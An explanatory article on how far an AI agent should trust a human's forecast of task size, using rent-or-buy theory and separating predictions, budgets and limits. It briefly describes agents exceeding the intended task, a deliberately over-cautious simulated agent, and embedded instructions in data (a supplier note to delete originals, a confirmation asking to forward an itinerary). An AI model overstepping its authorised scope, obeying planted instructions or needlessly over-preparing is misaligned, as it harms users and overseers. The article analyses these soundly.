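# How far an AI agent should defer to a fallible human forecast of task scope

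## What it means to defer to a forecast of task scope

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. The developer or user who assigns the task often estimates its size, such as forty invoices, an afternoon's work, or a quick fix. The estimate may be wrong, and the agent has to decide how much to rely on it before being able to check it.

Everything that follows uses one example, in which an agent has to process records that arrive one after another. Processing a record by hand takes 1 unit of work. At any point the agent can instead build a tool, which takes 10 units, and every further record then takes no work. The developer says how many records to expect, but the agent learns the true number only when the records stop arriving.

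Suppose the developer forecasts 40 records, and building the tool before the first record takes as much work in all as processing 10 by hand. If 40 records do come, the tool saves the work of processing 30 by hand. If only 3 come, building it takes more work than processing them by hand, because the tool saves work only when there are more than 10 records. The first few records look the same whether or not the total will pass 10, so at the start the developer's number may be the only information the agent has.

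Computer scientists call this the ski rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis by the day or buy them once for a larger sum. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) describes the problem as balancing per-use costs against an irreversible investment when the time horizon is unknown.

Agents that write their own scripts face a similar problem. In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) gave four commercial models streams of 60 numeric problems drawn from eight types and let each model write at most three reusable scripts per stream. Three types came up often and five rarely, and the models did not know which were which. On these streams, waiting to write a script until a type came up a second time earned 43.0 points on average, against 34.6 for scripting at first sight. When Wang and Xu presented the same streams as coloured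 balls to keep or pass, the models made 4% to 28% of their commitments at first sight. When the models had to write working scripts, the share rose to 88% to 100%. The streams are synthetic and two of the four models ran with their reasoning switched off, so the exact rates may not carry over to everyday use. The models also had no human forecast of how often each type would recur, the kind of figure the developer supplies in the records example.

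Task length is how much work a task turns out to need, counted in steps, items or time. In the example, it is the number of records. Task scope includes both the length and the range of things the agent is to do or change. A task involving forty records in one table can be as long as one involving forty records split between payroll and the customer database, but the two differ in scope. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) uses "scope" in a similar way, for the files, tools and steps that a task needs.

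The difference matters when somebody checks a forecast against the outcome. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, describe a software project that seemed to have overrun its estimate by 50%. Most of that apparent overrun came from functions added during the project, and once the researchers adjusted for them, the overrun was 10%.

A forecast is a human's statement, made before or during the work, of how long or large the task will be. An agent defers to a forecast when it acts on it although its own evidence alone would have led it to act otherwise. Suppose a developer says there will be 40 records, but the agent finds a log showing that the last five batches each held 4 or 5. If the agent builds a tool to process the records anyway, it defers. If the log had shown batches of 40, the agent would have built the tool without being told,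 so building it would not be deference. Identifying deference therefore requires knowing what the agent would have done without the forecast. An agent also defers if it keeps working by hand because the developer said "only five", despite a log full of large batches.

### Prediction, budget and authorised limit

A developer who says "this is a two-hour job" may mean any of three things, and the definition of deference fits only one.

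The sentence may be the developer's prediction that the work will take about two hours, which evidence can refute. It may be a budget, meaning that the developer plans to spend two hours, perhaps because the result seems worth only that much. Evidence that the job is longer gives the developer a reason to revise the budget, but that decision belongs to the developer. Or the sentence may set an authorised limit on what the agent may do or spend, which holds whether or not any forecast is accurate.

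Suppose an agent was given a figure of two hours for a task, and after an hour and fifty minutes half the work remains. If it took the figure as a prediction, it should drop it, plan for a longer job, and probably mention the change. If it took the figure as a budget, it should report the shortfall now and work towards a useful stopping place. It can run over by five minutes to avoid leaving a file half-written, and account for the overrun afterwards. If it took the figure as a limit, it should stop at two hours, even when ten more minutes would clearly finish the job. The person who set a budget or a limit can raise it, but only a budget leaves the agent a little room to judge for itself whether to run over.

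Software managers have confused these meanings for decades. McConnell (2006) defines an estimate as a prediction of how long a project will take or what it will cost, and warns that executives who ask for one often want a commitment, or a plan to meet a target they have already chosen. The public can confuse them too. Two of Grimstad's team surveyed Norwegian software projects, comparing the effort used with the effort the contractors had thought most likely, and found larger deviations in government projects. A national newspaper reported this as yearly overruns of six billion kroner, and members of parliament took it as proof of wasted public money. But the survey didn't cover budgets, which usually include a buffer on top of the most likely figure, so the true budget overrun was probably much smaller.

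The same confusion turned up inside a single company whose projects the researchers followed for two years. They asked for the most likely effort each time, but most of the estimates they received were something else, usually the most likely effort plus a buffer. Estimates of the most likely effort fell short of the actual effort by 11% on average, whereas projects whose estimates included a buffer used 8% less effort than estimated. With the buffers removed, the two groups were about equally accurate. An agent told only "two hours" can't tell whether that is the most likely effort or includes a buffer.

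Developers can now give an agent a budget as either a hint or an enforced cap, though Anthropic uses the word "budget" for both. Its *Task budgets* documents a setting that gives a model a token allowance for a whole task and a running countdown. The company calls the allowance "a soft hint, not a hard cap." The model may exceed it when stopping mid-action would do more damage than finishing, and the developer can extend it partway through. A separate setting cuts off the output of each request at a fixed length. In another Anthropic product, a budget is a cap that the platform enforces. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates this on an agent writing a market brief, with the cap set deliberately low at ten cents. The session paused at twelve cents (a request already under way is allowed to finish) after eleven tool calls, before the agent had produced any text for the user. Although the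 job needed more money, the agent could continue only after Avilla raised the cap to five dollars. It then picked up where it had stopped and finished at $1.83, about eighteen times the original cap.

A limit does not depend on technical enforcement. A user who writes "don't touch the billing tables" has set one, even if the agent has the password. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that being able to delete the files in a workspace does not give an agent permission to do so. Conventional software uses access rules that either allow an action or block it, but an agent gets much of its authority from ordinary sentences, which are ambiguous.

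The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, adopts the strict reading (OpenAI, 2025). It calls for an agreed "scope of autonomy" that includes the time and money the agent may spend. The agent must stay within this scope until the original user or developer explicitly changes it, even when going further looks to be in the user's interest. If the task does not fit, the agent tells the user and asks for approval.

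Obeying a limit is therefore not deference in the sense used here. An agent can be quite sure that the developer's two-hour estimate is bad and still stop after two hours, because stopping does not require believing the estimate. The question of how far to trust a forecast applies only to the part of the developer's sentence that is a prediction.

### Hard cases

People often express a prediction and a limit in the same few words. For example, a user might report a wrong total on an invoice and add "just a quick fix". The agent then finds that three parts of the program each calculate the total differently, and that the fault will keep coming back until somebody merges them. This refutes the user's prediction that the work would be short. But the user probably also meant that not much should change, and the discovery doesn't alter that wish. The agent may conclude that the proper repair is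 long, but not that the user has agreed to a redesign.

Yin and Feng built a version of this situation into a benchmark of 121 code edits. In 18 of them, the request sounds local but the edit also has to reach a file that a text search will not find. Their method starts with the smallest plausible change and widens the search one level whenever a check fails, and it recovers all 18. This is a sensible way to find out how far the fault extends, but the benchmark's hidden edit is part of the assignment, so widening the edit raises no question of permission. The invoice user has not assigned a wider edit. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a general expectation that an agent given instructions with gaps will fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. On that reading, the agent can look into all three calculations without asking but should ask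 before it merges them.

A limit may rest on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the developer in the records example says to expect 6 records and to spend no more than 8. Before starting, the agent finds an order form that lists 100. Building the tool is now the obvious plan, but it would take 10, which is over the limit. The agent still needs permission to exceed the limit, even though the developer would probably allow 10 after learning about the 100 records. The developer might instead prefer to drop the job, process only the first few records, or give the whole batch to somebody else. The order form is therefore a reason to ask at once, because processing eight records by hand would use up the allowance and the tool would still take 10.

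Evidence and instructions can also arrive in one message. For example, the first record might include a note from the supplier: "5,000 in this batch; delete the originals when done." The number is evidence about the length of the task, so the agent can weigh it against the developer's figure, allowing for the chance that the supplier is wrong or lying. The instruction to delete has no authority, because the supplier did not assign the task. *MobileGrail* (2026), which deals with agents that operate phones, makes the same distinction. If a user asks for a calendar entry, the agent may take the address from a booking confirmation, but the user has not authorised it to follow an instruction in the confirmation to forward the itinerary to a stranger.

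The agent will often be unable to tell whether the speaker meant a prediction or a limit. An agent that mistakes a prediction for a limit will stop early or ask a needless question, while one that makes the opposite mistake will spend time or change things without permission. The second mistake seems to be the more common complaint. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 498 reports of agents going beyond the intended task and 81 of agents asking unnecessarily.

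### Following the forecast blindly, and ignoring it

If the developer's number is purely a prediction and sets no limit, the most deferential policy is to do exactly what would be best if the number were true. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024) treats this policy as its warm-up case. For the records, it means building the tool at once if the forecast is 10 or more, and otherwise working by hand to the end. When the developer is right, no plan takes less work. But if the developer says 6 and 500 records come, the agent processes all 500 by hand, when building the tool at the start would have taken only as much work as processing 10. The excess grows without limit as the task gets longer. The agent knows the forecast was wrong once the seventh record arrives, but the policy gives it no way to use that information.

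In cases beyond the example, sticking to a wrong estimate can make a task fail rather than just make it more expensive. When Yin and Feng removed the widening step from their method, so that the agent kept its first estimate whatever the checks showed, success fell from 100% to 85.1%, and the agent failed exactly the 18 tasks with misleading wording. The runs were simulated and the estimate was the agent's own, so they illustrate the danger of never revising an estimate but don't measure how agents treat a human's forecast.

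At the other extreme, the agent ignores the developer's forecast and relies on its own evidence, or on a fixed habit where it has none. This protects it from bad forecasts but also forfeits the benefit of good ones. If it works by hand until it has seen enough records to expect more, then on a task of 500 records it does handwork that the developer could have spared it. If it prepares thoroughly every time, it does unnecessary work on every small job. Yin and Feng simulated a deliberately over-cautious agent of this second kind on a request to swap one icon on a web page. It read all seven files in the project and ran up about eleven times the necessary cost.

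Algorithms with predictions fall between these extremes. They are designed to give near-optimal results when a forecast is accurate (consistency) and to limit the loss when it is not (robustness). The theory was developed mostly for forecasts from machine-learning models, so applying it to a developer's remark is an inference. The remark may deserve more or less trust than a model's output, depending on where it came from. A developer who says 40 may be guessing, or may be reading the number off a signed order that the agent has never seen.

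## Consistency and robustness in the rent-or-buy model

Computer scientists use the competitive ratio to compare an agent's possible plans when the number of records is unknown. For every number that might arrive, they divide the work a plan takes by the work the best plan would have taken had the number been known from the start. The competitive ratio is the largest of these quotients. A plan with a ratio of 2 never takes more than twice the work of the best plan for the number of records that arrives.

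The tool in the example costs b = 10 units, so the lowest possible cost with hindsight is the smaller of 10 and the number of records. Without hindsight, the agent can only choose when to build. "Building at record t" means processing t − 1 records by hand and building the tool just before record t. If there are fewer than t records, this plan costs 1 unit per record. Otherwise it costs t − 1 + 10 units.

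### Acting without a forecast

Suppose first that the developer has given no number. One sensible plan is to build the tool at record 10. If fewer than 10 records come, this plan is optimal in hindsight. If 10 or more come, the agent spends 9 + 10 = 19 units where 10 would have been enough, so the ratio is 1.9. Under this break-even rule, the agent works by hand until it has spent about as many units as the tool takes to build. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (2025) credits Karlin and colleagues with first analyzing the rule. If the tool takes b units to build, the ratio is 2 − 1/b, which most papers round to 2.

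No other fixed plan has a lower ratio than building at record 10. An opponent who knows that the agent will build the tool at record t can stop the records right after that one, when the agent has used the tool only once. The agent has then spent t + 9 units, while the best choice in hindsight would have used t or 10, whichever is less. Building at record 5 therefore uses 14 units where 5 would have been enough, a ratio of 2.8. Building at record 9 uses 18 instead of 9, and building at record 11 uses 20 instead of 10, both a ratio of 2. If the agent never builds, the ratio has no upper bound. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) gives the same limit for any price B, as 1 + (B − 1)/B.

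The opponent is only a way of finding the worst case, and the model doesn't assume that anyone stops the records on purpose. But protecting against the worst case makes the agent less efficient in ordinary cases. On every long task it uses 19 units instead of 10, even when the developer knew all along that 40 records were coming.

### Trusting the forecast completely

Blind trust, the policy of acting as if the developer's number were true, has a ratio of 1 when the number is right. When the developer says 5 and 1,000 records come, the agent spends 1,000 units against 10, a ratio of 100. With 10,000 records the ratio is 1,000, and no figure caps it. (In the other direction the damage has a ceiling. If the developer says 40 and a single record comes, the agent spends 10 units against 1.)

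Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018), in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, found the same weakness in caching. A computer can keep only a few items in fast memory and has to decide which to throw out when a new one arrives. With perfect knowledge, it should throw out the item it won't need again for the longest time. If it applies this rule to predicted times, a bad predictor can make it keep a useless item indefinitely, and the competitive ratio grows without limit as the predictions get worse.

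They also tried the obvious repair of first discarding any item whose predicted time had already passed, but this fails too. In their counterexample, the predicted times for three busy items are always two steps too early, so the repaired rule keeps discarding items just before they are needed. In the records task, dropping a forecast once events have refuted it does help, because the agent can return to the break-even rule when a sixth record follows a forecast of 5. The caching example shows that this does not work for every kind of task.

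### Two guarantees instead of one

The performance of an agent that uses a forecast depends on whether the forecast is right, so researchers measure it with two competitive ratios. Consistency is the ratio when the forecast is exactly right, and robustness is the ratio when the forecast may be wrong by any amount. Lower is better for both. Blind trust has a consistency of 1 but no finite robustness. The break-even rule ignores the forecast, so its consistency and robustness are both 1.9.

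Both terms date from 2018, but "robustness" has since changed its meaning. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii defined consistency much as above, but they called an algorithm "robust" if its performance worsened gradually as the predictions got worse, and "competitive" if its ratio had a cap that held for every prediction. Later that year, Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar studied ski rental in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* and used "robustness" for the cap. That is now the usual sense, and *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), uses it too. The gradual worsening is now usually called smoothness.

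Ideally, an agent would have a consistency of 1 and a robustness no worse than it would have without the forecast. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020) set out this aim in *Algorithms with Predictions* and add that it may be hard to reach. This is impossible for the records, because an agent that gains anything from correct forecasts has to accept a worst case above 1.9.

Robustness has to hold for every forecast, including one chosen to do harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues make this explicit by letting a malicious source supply the advice. The proofs depend only on the forecast's value, not on how it was produced, so it is fairly safe to infer that the guarantees also cover a developer's guess, provided that the task has the rent-or-buy form.

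### The Purohit rule

Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar proposed a rule between blind trust and the break-even rule. It has one adjustable trust parameter, λ, which is above 0 and at most 1. Smaller values mean more trust. The agent builds at record λb if the forecast is at least b, and at record b/λ otherwise, rounding up to a whole number where necessary.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and building the tool takes as much work as processing 10 records by hand. If the forecast is 40 records, the agent processes four by hand and builds the tool before the fifth. It waits because the forecast may be wrong and processing a few records by hand first adds little work. If the forecast is 5 but records keep coming, the agent works by hand past the tenth record, then abandons the forecast and builds the tool before the twentieth.

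The two guarantees follow from checking each kind of forecast when it is right and when it is wrong.

Suppose the forecast is at least b, and let k be λb rounded up. If the forecast is right, at least b records come. The agent spends k − 1 + b units and the best choice in hindsight takes b, so the ratio is 1 + (k − 1)/b. Rounding up adds less than 1, so k − 1 is less than λb and the ratio is less than 1 + λ. If the forecast is wrong, the ratio is highest when the records stop at record k, right after the agent has built the tool. The ratio is then (k − 1 + b)/k, or 1 + (b − 1)/k. Since k is at least λb, this is less than 1 + 1/λ.

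Now suppose the forecast is below b, and let m be b/λ rounded up. If the forecast is right, fewer than b records come and the agent processes them all by hand, as it would with hindsight, so the ratio is 1. If the forecast is wrong, the worst case is that record m arrives and the agent builds after all. It has then used m − 1 + b units, when building at the start would have used only b. The ratio is 1 + (m − 1)/b, which is again less than 1 + 1/λ.

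Taking the worse of the two kinds of forecast, the consistency is at most 1 + λ and the robustness at most 1 + 1/λ. For a price of 10, the exact worst cases are these:

| λ | Forecast of 10 or more: build at record | Forecast below 10: build at record | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 50 | 1.1 | 5.9 |

At λ = 1 the two branches coincide, and the agent follows the break-even rule whatever the developer forecasts. At λ = 0.5, a correct forecast of 40 records reduces the total work from 19 units to 14. The worst case is 29 units when 10 would have been enough, which happens if the developer forecasts fewer than 10 records and at least 20 arrive. At λ = 0.2, the same correct forecast reduces the total to 11 units, but the worst case rises to 59 against the same 10. The ratios at λ = 0.5 are 1.4 and 2.9, slightly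 below the 1.5 and 3 given by the formulas, because the agent builds just before handling the threshold record, which saves one unit of handwork.

If the developer forecasts 5 records but 1,000 come, an agent that trusts the forecast blindly spends 1,000 units. An agent that follows the Purohit rule spends 29 units with λ = 0.5 and 59 with λ = 0.2, and it would spend the same if a million records came.

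Setting λ below 0.1 has no benefit when the tool takes this much work to build. With λ = 0.1, the agent already builds immediately after any forecast of 10 or more, so its consistency is 1 and can't improve. A smaller λ would only make the agent wait longer to build the tool after a forecast that was too low. With λ = 0.05, for example, it would process 199 records by hand before building.

### How little of the forecast the rule uses

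The rule uses the forecast only to check whether it reaches 10. The agent treats forecasts of 11 and 4,000 alike, and it treats 2 and 9 alike. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that using the exact forecast would not improve the two guarantees. They study rules that receive a single yes-or-no answer about whether the task is short, and prove that no deterministic rule can get a better pair of guarantees from more information about the task's length if that information may be false.

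The agent could therefore ask only whether there will be more than ten records, which a developer may be sure of even without knowing whether there will be 40 or 70. This also helps with vague forecasts. Zhao and colleagues point out that free text must be translated into a defined quantity before any of these theorems applies to it, and "an afternoon's work" is not a number of records. But the agent only has to decide whether the phrase means more than ten records, which is easy for many such phrases. The approach is weakest when the forecast is close to ten, because a difference of one record can then change the whole plan. The two worst cases treated here do not show how the cost depends on the size of the error.

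### Why no fixed plan escapes the trade-off

Wei and Zhang (2020) show in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that, for large b, no rule can be more consistent than the Purohit rule without being less robust. They note that their result for deterministic rules had also appeared in two earlier papers, one by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

The proof compares two tasks that the agent can't tell apart. Suppose the developer forecasts 40 records, and the agent's rule has a consistency of 1.4. If 40 records come, the agent can use at most 14 units. Working by hand throughout would take 40 units, so the agent has to build at some point. Building at record t takes t + 9 units in total, so t can be at most 5.

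If the forecast is wrong and the records stop at t, the agent has seen the same forecast and records up to then as it would have if the forecast were right. A deterministic rule therefore makes it build at the same point. It uses t + 9 units when t would have been enough. With t = 5 the ratio is 14/5, or 2.8, and with any smaller t it is worse. A deterministic rule with a consistency of 1.4 therefore has a robustness of at least 2.8.

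For general b, an agent with consistency 1 + λ must build no later than record λb + 1. If the opponent stops the task at the record where the agent builds, the ratio is at least 1 + (b − 1)/(λb + 1). As b grows, this bound approaches 1 + 1/λ, the ratio that the Purohit rule guarantees.

At a price of 10, a small gap remains between the Purohit rule and the best possible robustness. Angelopoulos and colleagues worked out the exact limit. For a consistency of 1 + (k − 1)/b, the best possible robustness is 1 + (b − 1)/k, where k is any whole number from 1 to b. At a consistency of 1.4, the limit is 2.8, compared with 2.9 for the Purohit rule. At a consistency of 1.1, it is 5.5, compared with 5.9. The rule from Angelopoulos and colleagues reaches the limit by treating low forecasts a little differently.

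With k = 1, their formula gives a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 10, so perfect consistency needn't mean unlimited risk. The agent builds at once when the developer forecasts at least 10 records, and follows the break-even rule when the developer forecasts fewer. If the forecast is right, this costs the same as blind trust. If it is too low, the agent spends at most 19 units. The worst ratio occurs when, for example, the developer forecasts 40 records and only one arrives, so the agent spends 10 units instead of 1. At a price of 10, the agent therefore has no reason in this model to trust a low forecast blindly. The guarantee is weaker for expensive tools because the plan's robustness equals the price. If a tool costs 1,000 units, the agent could spend that much on a single record.

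All of this assumes that the agent learns about the task's length only by counting records. If the first record includes a note giving the size of the batch, the agent can tell the two tasks apart, and the proof no longer applies. Combining such evidence with the forecast requires different methods.

How severe the trade-off is also depends on the task. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii give the example of looking up a name in a sorted list, starting from a guess about its position. The search moves outwards from the guess in steps that keep doubling until it passes the name, then finishes with an ordinary binary search. A good guess saves most of the comparisons, and a very bad one requires at most about twice as many as searching without it, so an agent can follow hints of this kind freely.

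Choosing the order of jobs is an intermediate case. Suppose an agent has two jobs and wants to keep the sum of their finishing times low, so it starts with the one the developer expects to be shorter. If the developer has them the wrong way round, the sum is still less than twice the best possible. Wei and Zhang show that full trust in the forecasts gives a robustness of 2, and that the agent can reduce this to 4/3 by ignoring them and dividing its time equally between the jobs. With n jobs, the robustness under full trust rises to n. The records case is harder because the agent can't recover what it spends on the tool, and because the loss from not having the tool can grow without limit if the task is open-ended.

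### Leaving the moment to chance

The opponent in these proofs relies on knowing in advance when the agent will build. If the agent picks the moment at random, the opponent knows only the probabilities. Without a forecast, the best random rule has an expected cost of at most e/(e − 1) times the hindsight cost, or about 1.58, compared with 2 for the break-even rule when b is large.

Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar combined this with a forecast. If the forecast is at least b, the agent picks a random record between 1 and λb and builds there. If the forecast is lower, it picks one between 1 and b/λ. In both cases later records are somewhat more likely than earlier ones. With a price of b = 10, λ = 0.5 and a forecast of 40, the agent builds at record 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of roughly 16%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 24%. If 40 records come, the expected cost is 12.2 units, compared with 14 under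 the fixed rule. Working through the other cases gives an expected consistency of 1.22 and an expected robustness of 2.44, both better than the 1.4 and 2.9 in the table.

For large b, the random rule has a consistency of λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) and a robustness of 1/(1 − e^(−λ)). An agent that accepts a robustness of 3 gets a consistency of 1.5 from a fixed rule and about 1.22 from a random one. The 2018 paper originally gave a slightly stronger robustness bound for small b than its proof supported, and has since been corrected. The corrected bound is 3.34 for a purchase price of b = 10 and λ = 0.5. At such low prices, calculating the worst case directly is better than relying on the general formula.

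Wei and Zhang prove that no random rule does better when b is large. They write p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on for the probabilities of building at each record. Consistency limits one weighted sum of these probabilities, and robustness limits another for each length at which the task might end, so the question becomes whether these linear conditions have a solution. In the solution they find, the agent exactly meets the robustness limit at every early stopping point, which fixes the probabilities one after another. These probabilities give the best possible consistency for a given robustness γ, which is γ ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)), the same curve as above.

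The gain from a random rule is less attractive for an agent because it holds only on average. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (Dinitz, Im and colleagues, 2023) studies how a single run can turn out when there is no forecast. If the task ends when renting would have cost half the tool's price, the best random rule costs more than twice the hindsight cost in about 37% of runs, which the break-even rule never does. An agent also can't run the rule many times and keep the best result, as one can with an ordinary calculation, because it can't undo building the tool.

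The forecast doesn't remove this problem. With λ = 0.5, if the developer forecasts 5 records and exactly 5 come, the random rule still makes the agent build the tool in about one run in ten. In those runs, the agent does at least twice the necessary work by chance, even though the forecast was correct. If the developer forecasts 40 records and only 2 come, the agent builds the tool in about a third of runs, whereas under the fixed rule it would have handled both records by hand.

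An agent that handles hundreds of small jobs for one customer could reasonably aim for the best average result, because good and bad draws would largely cancel out. For one large job, the fixed rule seems better. One compromise is a random rule that never exceeds a chosen ratio, and Dinitz and colleagues derive the best such rule. If the cap is 3 and the price is large, their formula gives an expected ratio of about 1.68, not much above the 1.58 available without a cap. Their results are for the case without a forecast.

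The average also depends on the task's length being independent of the draw. If a user sees the agent start on a tool, decides the job has got out of hand and cancels it, they are acting like the opponent in the proof, and the expected ratio no longer holds. Agents built on language models already vary from run to run, but that isn't enough, because the guarantee holds for particular probabilities and there is no reason to expect ordinary variation to match them.

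Tossing a coin between blind trust and the break-even rule does not solve the problem either. If the developer forecasts 5 records and 1,000 arrive, an agent that trusts blindly half the time has an expected cost of about 510 units, against an optimum of 10, and its expected cost grows with the length of the task. Zhao and colleagues note that any mixture that gives some weight to an unbounded plan is also unbounded.

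### What the theory does not settle

None of these results gives a value for λ. Of any two rows in the table, one is better in the first column and the other is better in the second, and Angelopoulos and colleagues say that in such cases it is hard to argue for one over the other. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii leave the choice to the algorithm's user, who may choose a small λ if highly confident in the forecasts or a larger one if averse to risk.

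Suppose, as a simplified case, that the developer forecasts 40 records and that either 40 or 5 arrive. With λ = 1, the agent spends 19 units if 40 arrive and 5 units if 5 arrive. With λ = 0.5, it spends 14 units either way. Trusting the forecast more, by lowering λ from 1 to 0.5, therefore saves 5 units if the developer is right and wastes 9 if not. It reduces the average total only if the developer is right more than 9 times in 14, or about 64% of the time. Worst-case analysis deliberately leaves out such probabilities, so its guarantees hold for any forecast but can't determine how much to trust a particular developer.

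Zhao and colleagues stress that the agent has to set λ before it knows the forecast's error, which becomes clear only once the task is over. An agent that adjusts its trust in the forecast during the task needs a signal it can observe in time to act on, and the adjusted rule needs a separate proof that it still has a guarantee.

A ratio may not be the right thing to limit, because similar ratios can involve very different amounts of wasted work. With λ = 0.2, the ratio is 5.5 when the forecast is too high and 5.9 when it is too low. In the first case the agent spends 11 units of work on a task that needed 2, wasting 9, and in the second it spends 59 on a task that needed 10, wasting 49. A developer who pays by the hour would care much more about the second error, while one who sends the agent many tiny jobs might mind the first more because it would happen repeatedly.

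The rule takes the price b as given, but an agent that has never built this tool has to estimate how much work it will take. If it expects 10 units and needs 30, the guarantees it calculated for b = 10 no longer hold. A tool may also leave some work to do on each record, such as checking the output. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* reports a result of Lotker, Patt-Shamir and Rawitz for a version of the problem in which some payments continue after buying. If a fraction a of the original work per record remains, the best expected ratio without a forecast is e/(e − 1 + a). With a fifth of the work remaining, that is about 1.42 instead of 1.58. The ratio falls because even the best plan in hindsight now includes work on every record, so the agent has less to lose by building the tool at the wrong time.

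## How the loss depends on the size and direction of the error

A developer who forecasts 40 records will usually be wrong, but seldom by a factor of a thousand. Consistency describes only the case where the forecast is exactly right, and robustness describes the worst case over all errors. The agent therefore also needs to know how its loss grows with the forecast error η, the absolute difference between the forecast length and the true length.

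### A guarantee that includes the error

Under the Purohit rule with λ = 0.5 and a tool that costs 10 units, the agent builds at record 5 after a forecast of 10 or more, and at record 20 after a lower one. Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar prove that the ratio of the agent's cost to the best cost in hindsight (OPT) is never more than the smaller of two numbers:

1 + 1/λ and (1 + λ) + η / ((1 − λ) × OPT)

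With λ = 0.5, these are 3 and 1.5 + 2η/OPT.

Suppose the developer forecasts 12 records and 8 arrive, so the error is 4. The agent builds at record 5 and uses 14 units where 8 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.75. The bound is 2.5. If the developer instead forecasts 8 records and 14 arrive, the error is 6. The agent processes all 14 by hand when building at the start would have taken 10 units, a ratio of 1.4. The bound in this case is 2.7.

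The proof shows that the agent wastes a lot only when the forecast error is large. After a high forecast, the agent never spends more than (1 + λ)b. That is much more than the best cost only if the task is shorter than b, and then the forecast was too high by at least the difference between b and the task's length. After a low forecast, the agent builds only if b/λ records arrive. If it builds, the forecast was too low by more than b/λ − b, which is 10 records in the example.

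Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, tighten the second number to (1 + λ)(1 + η/OPT), which gives 2.25 and 2.4 for the two examples. Both versions are upper limits, and the actual ratio does not always rise with the error. If the developer forecasts 40 records and 5 come, the agent has just built the tool and the ratio is 2.8. If only 4 come, the error is larger, but the agent has not yet built the tool and wastes nothing. A forecast of 40 for a task of 400 records is also harmless, because the agent would have built the tool at record 5 even with a correct forecast.

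Blind trust does well by this measure, since Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar show that its cost is at most OPT + η. In the first example, the agent would build at once and use 10 units instead of 14. An agent that could be sure the forecast error was small would therefore have no reason to hedge in this problem.

An agent can reduce the effect of the error further by choosing at random when to build. *Learning-Augmented Dynamic Power Management with Multiple States via New Ski Rental Bounds* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2021) studies when an idle processor should go to sleep, which is a rent-or-buy problem, and derives the lowest possible weight on the error for each level of consistency. The random rule from the previous section, with λ = 0.5 and a large price, has an expected cost of at most 1.27 × OPT + 1.27 × η. The best weight on η for the same consistency is about 0.28, but this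 guarantee has no cap for a single task when the error is very large. Over a long series of idle periods, the paper's algorithm can switch between such rules and keep the ratio to OPT close to 1.58 at worst, apart from a fixed starting cost. An agent that handles many similar jobs might be able to do the same.

### Building sooner after a short forecast

The Purohit rule has a needlessly high worst-case ratio when the developer forecasts few records. Suppose the forecast is 5 records and the agent builds at record 10 instead of record 20. If the forecast is right, the agent never reaches record 10, so the change doesn't affect what it spends. If the forecast is wrong, the agent spends at most 19 units instead of 29, which lowers the worst-case ratio from 2.9 to 1.9.

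The usual two guarantees, consistency and robustness, don't show this weakness because each is a maximum over all forecasts. With λ = 0.5, a forecast of 40 already leads to a ratio of 2.8 in the worst case, so improving the plan for a forecast of 5 hardly changes the overall figure. In *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Li, Christianson and Li (2025) compute both guarantees separately for each forecast. They call a rule strongly optimal if it has the best possible pair of guarantees overall and no other plan has a better pair for any single forecast. The Purohit rule is not strongly optimal, even when the tool is very expensive.

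It also fails for forecasts slightly above the price. Suppose the developer forecasts 11 records. Under the Purohit rule the agent builds at record 5, for a consistency of 1.4 and a robustness of 2.8. Suppose it instead does 11 records by hand and builds only if a twelfth arrives. It then spends 11 units when the forecast is right, a ratio of 1.1, and its worst ratio is 2.1. There is little reason to build early, because the tool would save only one unit on a task of 11. At this price, waiting until the task exceeds the forecast is at least as good on both measures for every forecast from 10 to 14. For forecasts of 15 to 17 it improves robustness but worsens consistency, and from 18 upwards it has no advantage on either measure. So the exact forecast helps the agent in some cases, although it can't improve the two overall guarantees.

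These improvements have a cost that neither measure records. If the developer forecasts 9 records and 10 come, an agent that builds at record 10 spends 19 units on a task that needed 10. An agent that waits until record 20 spends 10. Benomar and Perchet study the whole range of building points between these two. For λ = 0.5 and a forecast below 10, three of them compare as follows:

| Build at record | Cost if 10 records come | Cost if 12 come | Cost if 500 come | Worst ratio |
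|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 10 | 12 | 24 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 29 | 2.9 |

Waiting to build helps the agent if the developer's forecast is slightly wrong but hurts it if the forecast is badly wrong. Suppose the developer forecast 9 records, the tenth has just arrived, and the task will either end at 12 or run into the hundreds. Compared with building now, waiting until record 20 saves 7 units if the task ends at 12 and wastes 10 if it doesn't, so waiting is better only if the probability of ending at 12 is above about 59%. Benomar and Perchet also find that the building point with the smoothest guarantee does worse on average, assuming a fixed probability that the forecast is right about whether the task is long enough to justify building.

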